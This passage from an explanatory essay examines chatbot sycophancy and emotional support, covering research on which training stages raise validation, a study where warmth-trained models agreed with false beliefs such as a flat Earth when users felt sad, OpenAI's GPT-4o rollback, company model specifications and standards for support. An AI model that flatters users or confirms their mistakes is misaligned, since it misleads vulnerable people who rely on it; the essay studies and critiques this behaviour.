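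Many researchers blame the preference stage of training for sycophancy, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring three small open models after each stage of training. The table shows the models' combined scores on ELEPHANT's measures of validation, indirectness and accepting the user's assumptions.

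| Model | After predicting text | After example conversations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Validation rose sharply at the example stage in all three models, and nearly all the increase occurred before preference training began. Across this and two other tests of sycophancy, preference training raised scores in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

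Users' preferences may still be partly responsible. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, so the preferences may have entered indirectly. Small open models may also differ from commercial ones. And since ELEPHANT counts appropriate acknowledgment as sycophantic, part of the jump may come from the models learning ordinary courtesy.

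OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that feedback can affect how a commercial model behaves. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update after users complained of excessive validation. It said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time. Vecchione and colleagues note that OpenAI admitted it had not treated the problem as a safety concern that could block a launch. In *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, Silberling (2026) reports that the company kept other versions of GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, when GPT-4o was still its highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

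Training a model to sound kinder can also change what it agrees with. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine.

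The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user says they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat. Users who most need sympathy may therefore be the most likely to have their mistakes confirmed.

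Three of the models also went through the same training with cold, direct replies. They performed about as well as the originals or better, so the training process alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a test of refusals would have missed the problem.

These results do not contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that a friendly tone did not change a reply's influence on people in a conflict. Cheng and colleagues changed a reply's tone but kept its verdict fixed, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues trained the whole model, which changed its answers as well as its tone. A warm reply can still be accurate, but a developer who trains for warmth has to check that the model stays accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues tested older models on factual questions, so the size of the effect in emotional conversations with current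 models is uncertain.

System prompts are easier to change than training. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warmer, accuracy also tended to fall, but the drop was smaller and less consistent than with training. This result, the effects of instructions in FIGS, and the effects of the friend and therapist roles that Chi and colleagues tested suggest that an app's developer can shift the balance considerably without retraining the model, though perhaps not remove habits it learned earlier.

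### What developers and psychologists advise

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. An early 2025 version described the ideal as a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. This fits Linehan's advice to treat people as able to hear an honest doubt. But in the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use do not yet fully reflect the document. *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens* reports that OpenAI later added a principle of encouraging teenagers toward offline relationships and trusted resources.

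In October 2025, OpenAI also made emotional reliance on AI a focus of its safety work, alongside suicide, self-harm, psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes efforts to guide people towards friends, family or professionals and remind them to take breaks during long sessions. The company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that the same share expressed suicidal intent, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. NPR calculates that this share would be about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users.

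A target for emotional reliance tracks the harm that repeated comfort can do more closely than a count of validating sentences does. Whether it works depends on what OpenAI measures, because a single reply that recommends seeing friends may do little for someone who returns every night. The four-week trial of ChatGPT users did not establish whether heavy use causes dependence.

In Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic wants Claude always to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes this rule. For less urgent distress, the company relies more on judgment. The Decoder reports that it gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire. For example,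 suggesting a therapist would not help a woman who has just described her therapist's advice.

Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, told Axios that it is acceptable for Claude to say "something that's hard to hear" as a way of caring for the person (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). In *Protecting well being of users*, Anthropic presents its work on suicide and self-harm alongside its work on sycophancy, and says Claude should be honest about its limits as an AI. These documents set out what companies want their models to do, but can't show that the models do it.

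In a 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to use chatbots in place of care from a qualified professional. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the association, accepts that chatbots can help some people. But she told NPR that their safety measures can start to fail, and that they appeal to people who feel they would burden others. Advice to see a professional does little for those people unless it also addresses why they haven't seen one.

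### Peer support, clinical care or first aid

A developer also has to decide which kind of helper a general chatbot should resemble. One argument for the peer standard is that most people who complain to a chatbot about a bad day have not asked for treatment. Peer supporters treat people as equals, leave decisions to them, and don't turn ordinary sadness into a symptom. They don't ignore danger either, as SAMHSA's competencies show.

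But a chatbot has no recovery story to share. If it copies the rest of a peer supporter's role, it offers mainly acceptance and encouragement, which current models already provide in large amounts.

The case for holding AI systems to a clinical standard rests on what people tell them. Rottenberg told ChatGPT what her therapist needed to know, and she was in the same danger even though OpenAI had not designed ChatGPT as a therapist. Clinicians have also developed the most explicit guidance on when to affirm, doubt or act. Applying the British requirement that psychologists keep competing explanations in mind would correct many of the replies that sided with users in a conflict.

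Vecchione and colleagues stress that therapeutic care requires clinical judgment and institutional accountability as well as rapport. A chatbot that adopts a clinical manner without that judgment and accountability may encourage more trust than it deserves. It could also irritate the many users who want a short, sympathetic conversation rather than a risk questionnaire.

Mental health first aid offers a third standard. First-aiders are members of the public who learn to recognise trouble, respond without diagnosing it, and help the person reach someone better qualified. They don't need a licence or to have had similar problems themselves. A small project called *FirstAidBench* has adapted this approach into tests of whether AI models detect a crisis, hand the person over safely, and stay within a non-clinical role. Its developers call it a starting point and say useful work of this kind needs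 close collaboration with clinical experts.

First aid suits a general chatbot best because it requires little that a chatbot can't truthfully offer. But it is incomplete, because a chatbot can't sit with someone until help comes, as a first-aider at the scene can. First-aiders also usually deal with one episode, so their training is little help with someone who returns every evening with the same fear. A chatbot would also need Linehan's two tests to decide what to affirm, and a way to detect when its comfort has stopped helping. A service that presents itself as therapy should meet the clinical standard, including supervision by people who can step in.

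### The same message in a first chat and after ten others

If the man with the silent friend sent his message to a general chatbot he had never used before, a shorter version of the earlier well-judged reply would suit him: "Two days without a word from a close friend would worry most people. I can't tell why she's gone quiet. If the reason turned out to be ordinary, would you want to keep the friendship?"

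Unlike a human helper, the chatbot can't add that it would find the waiting hard too. It doesn't give a helpline number, because nothing he has written suggests danger and a number might make him feel he had said something alarming.

Now suppose he has already had ten such chats over two months, and the system can read them. Each time, the same friend had gone quiet and he planned to block her. Eight times, she replied within three days. He has repeatedly said he wants to keep her as a friend.

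His hurt makes as much sense as before, but there is now more evidence about his conclusion, because his own reports suggest that her silences usually end. If the chatbot simply tells him "She'll write back, she always does", he will probably feel better and return with the same question next time. It could instead reply: "I can see this hurts again. You've written to me about her silences ten times, and working out the reason hasn't helped for long. You've said you want to keep the friendship. Could you tell her what the waiting is like for you? And does anyone you trust know how often this happens?"

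The system should also look for changes across the ten chats. If he has started sleeping badly, stopped mentioning other friends or begun to write as though nothing will improve, it should ask about that before returning to the friendship. Ten chats alone don't show any of these changes, since he may be coping better each time and simply like to think aloud.

The history could also support his plan. If each silence followed an argument and the friend later admitted she was punishing him, blocking her might be both well grounded and good for him. A chatbot that kept suggesting innocent reasons for her silence would dismiss what he had learned.

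Without memory, the system would give him the same sensible first reply for the eleventh time, and neither he nor anyone reading only that chat would necessarily see a problem. The system could ask early on whether this has happened before, but that would work only if he answered candidly, and someone embarrassed about asking again might not.
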